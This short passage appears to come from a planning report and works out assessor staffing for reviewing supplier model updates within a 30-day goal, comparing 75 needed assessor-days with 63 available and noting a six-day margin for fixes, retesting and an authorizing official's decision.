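Three assessors are enough over the whole year, but the office can still run short when updates arrive together. If all five suppliers release updates in the same week, assessing them takes 75 assessor-days. The 30-day goal allows only about 21 working days, in which three assessors can supply about 63 assessor-days. The office would need a fourth assessor or have to finish at least one assessment late.

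Even a single update leaves little spare time. If one assessor spends 15 of the 21 working days examining it and finds a serious problem on the last day of testing, six days remain for the supplier to fix the problem, the team to retest the model, and the authorizing official to reach a decision.
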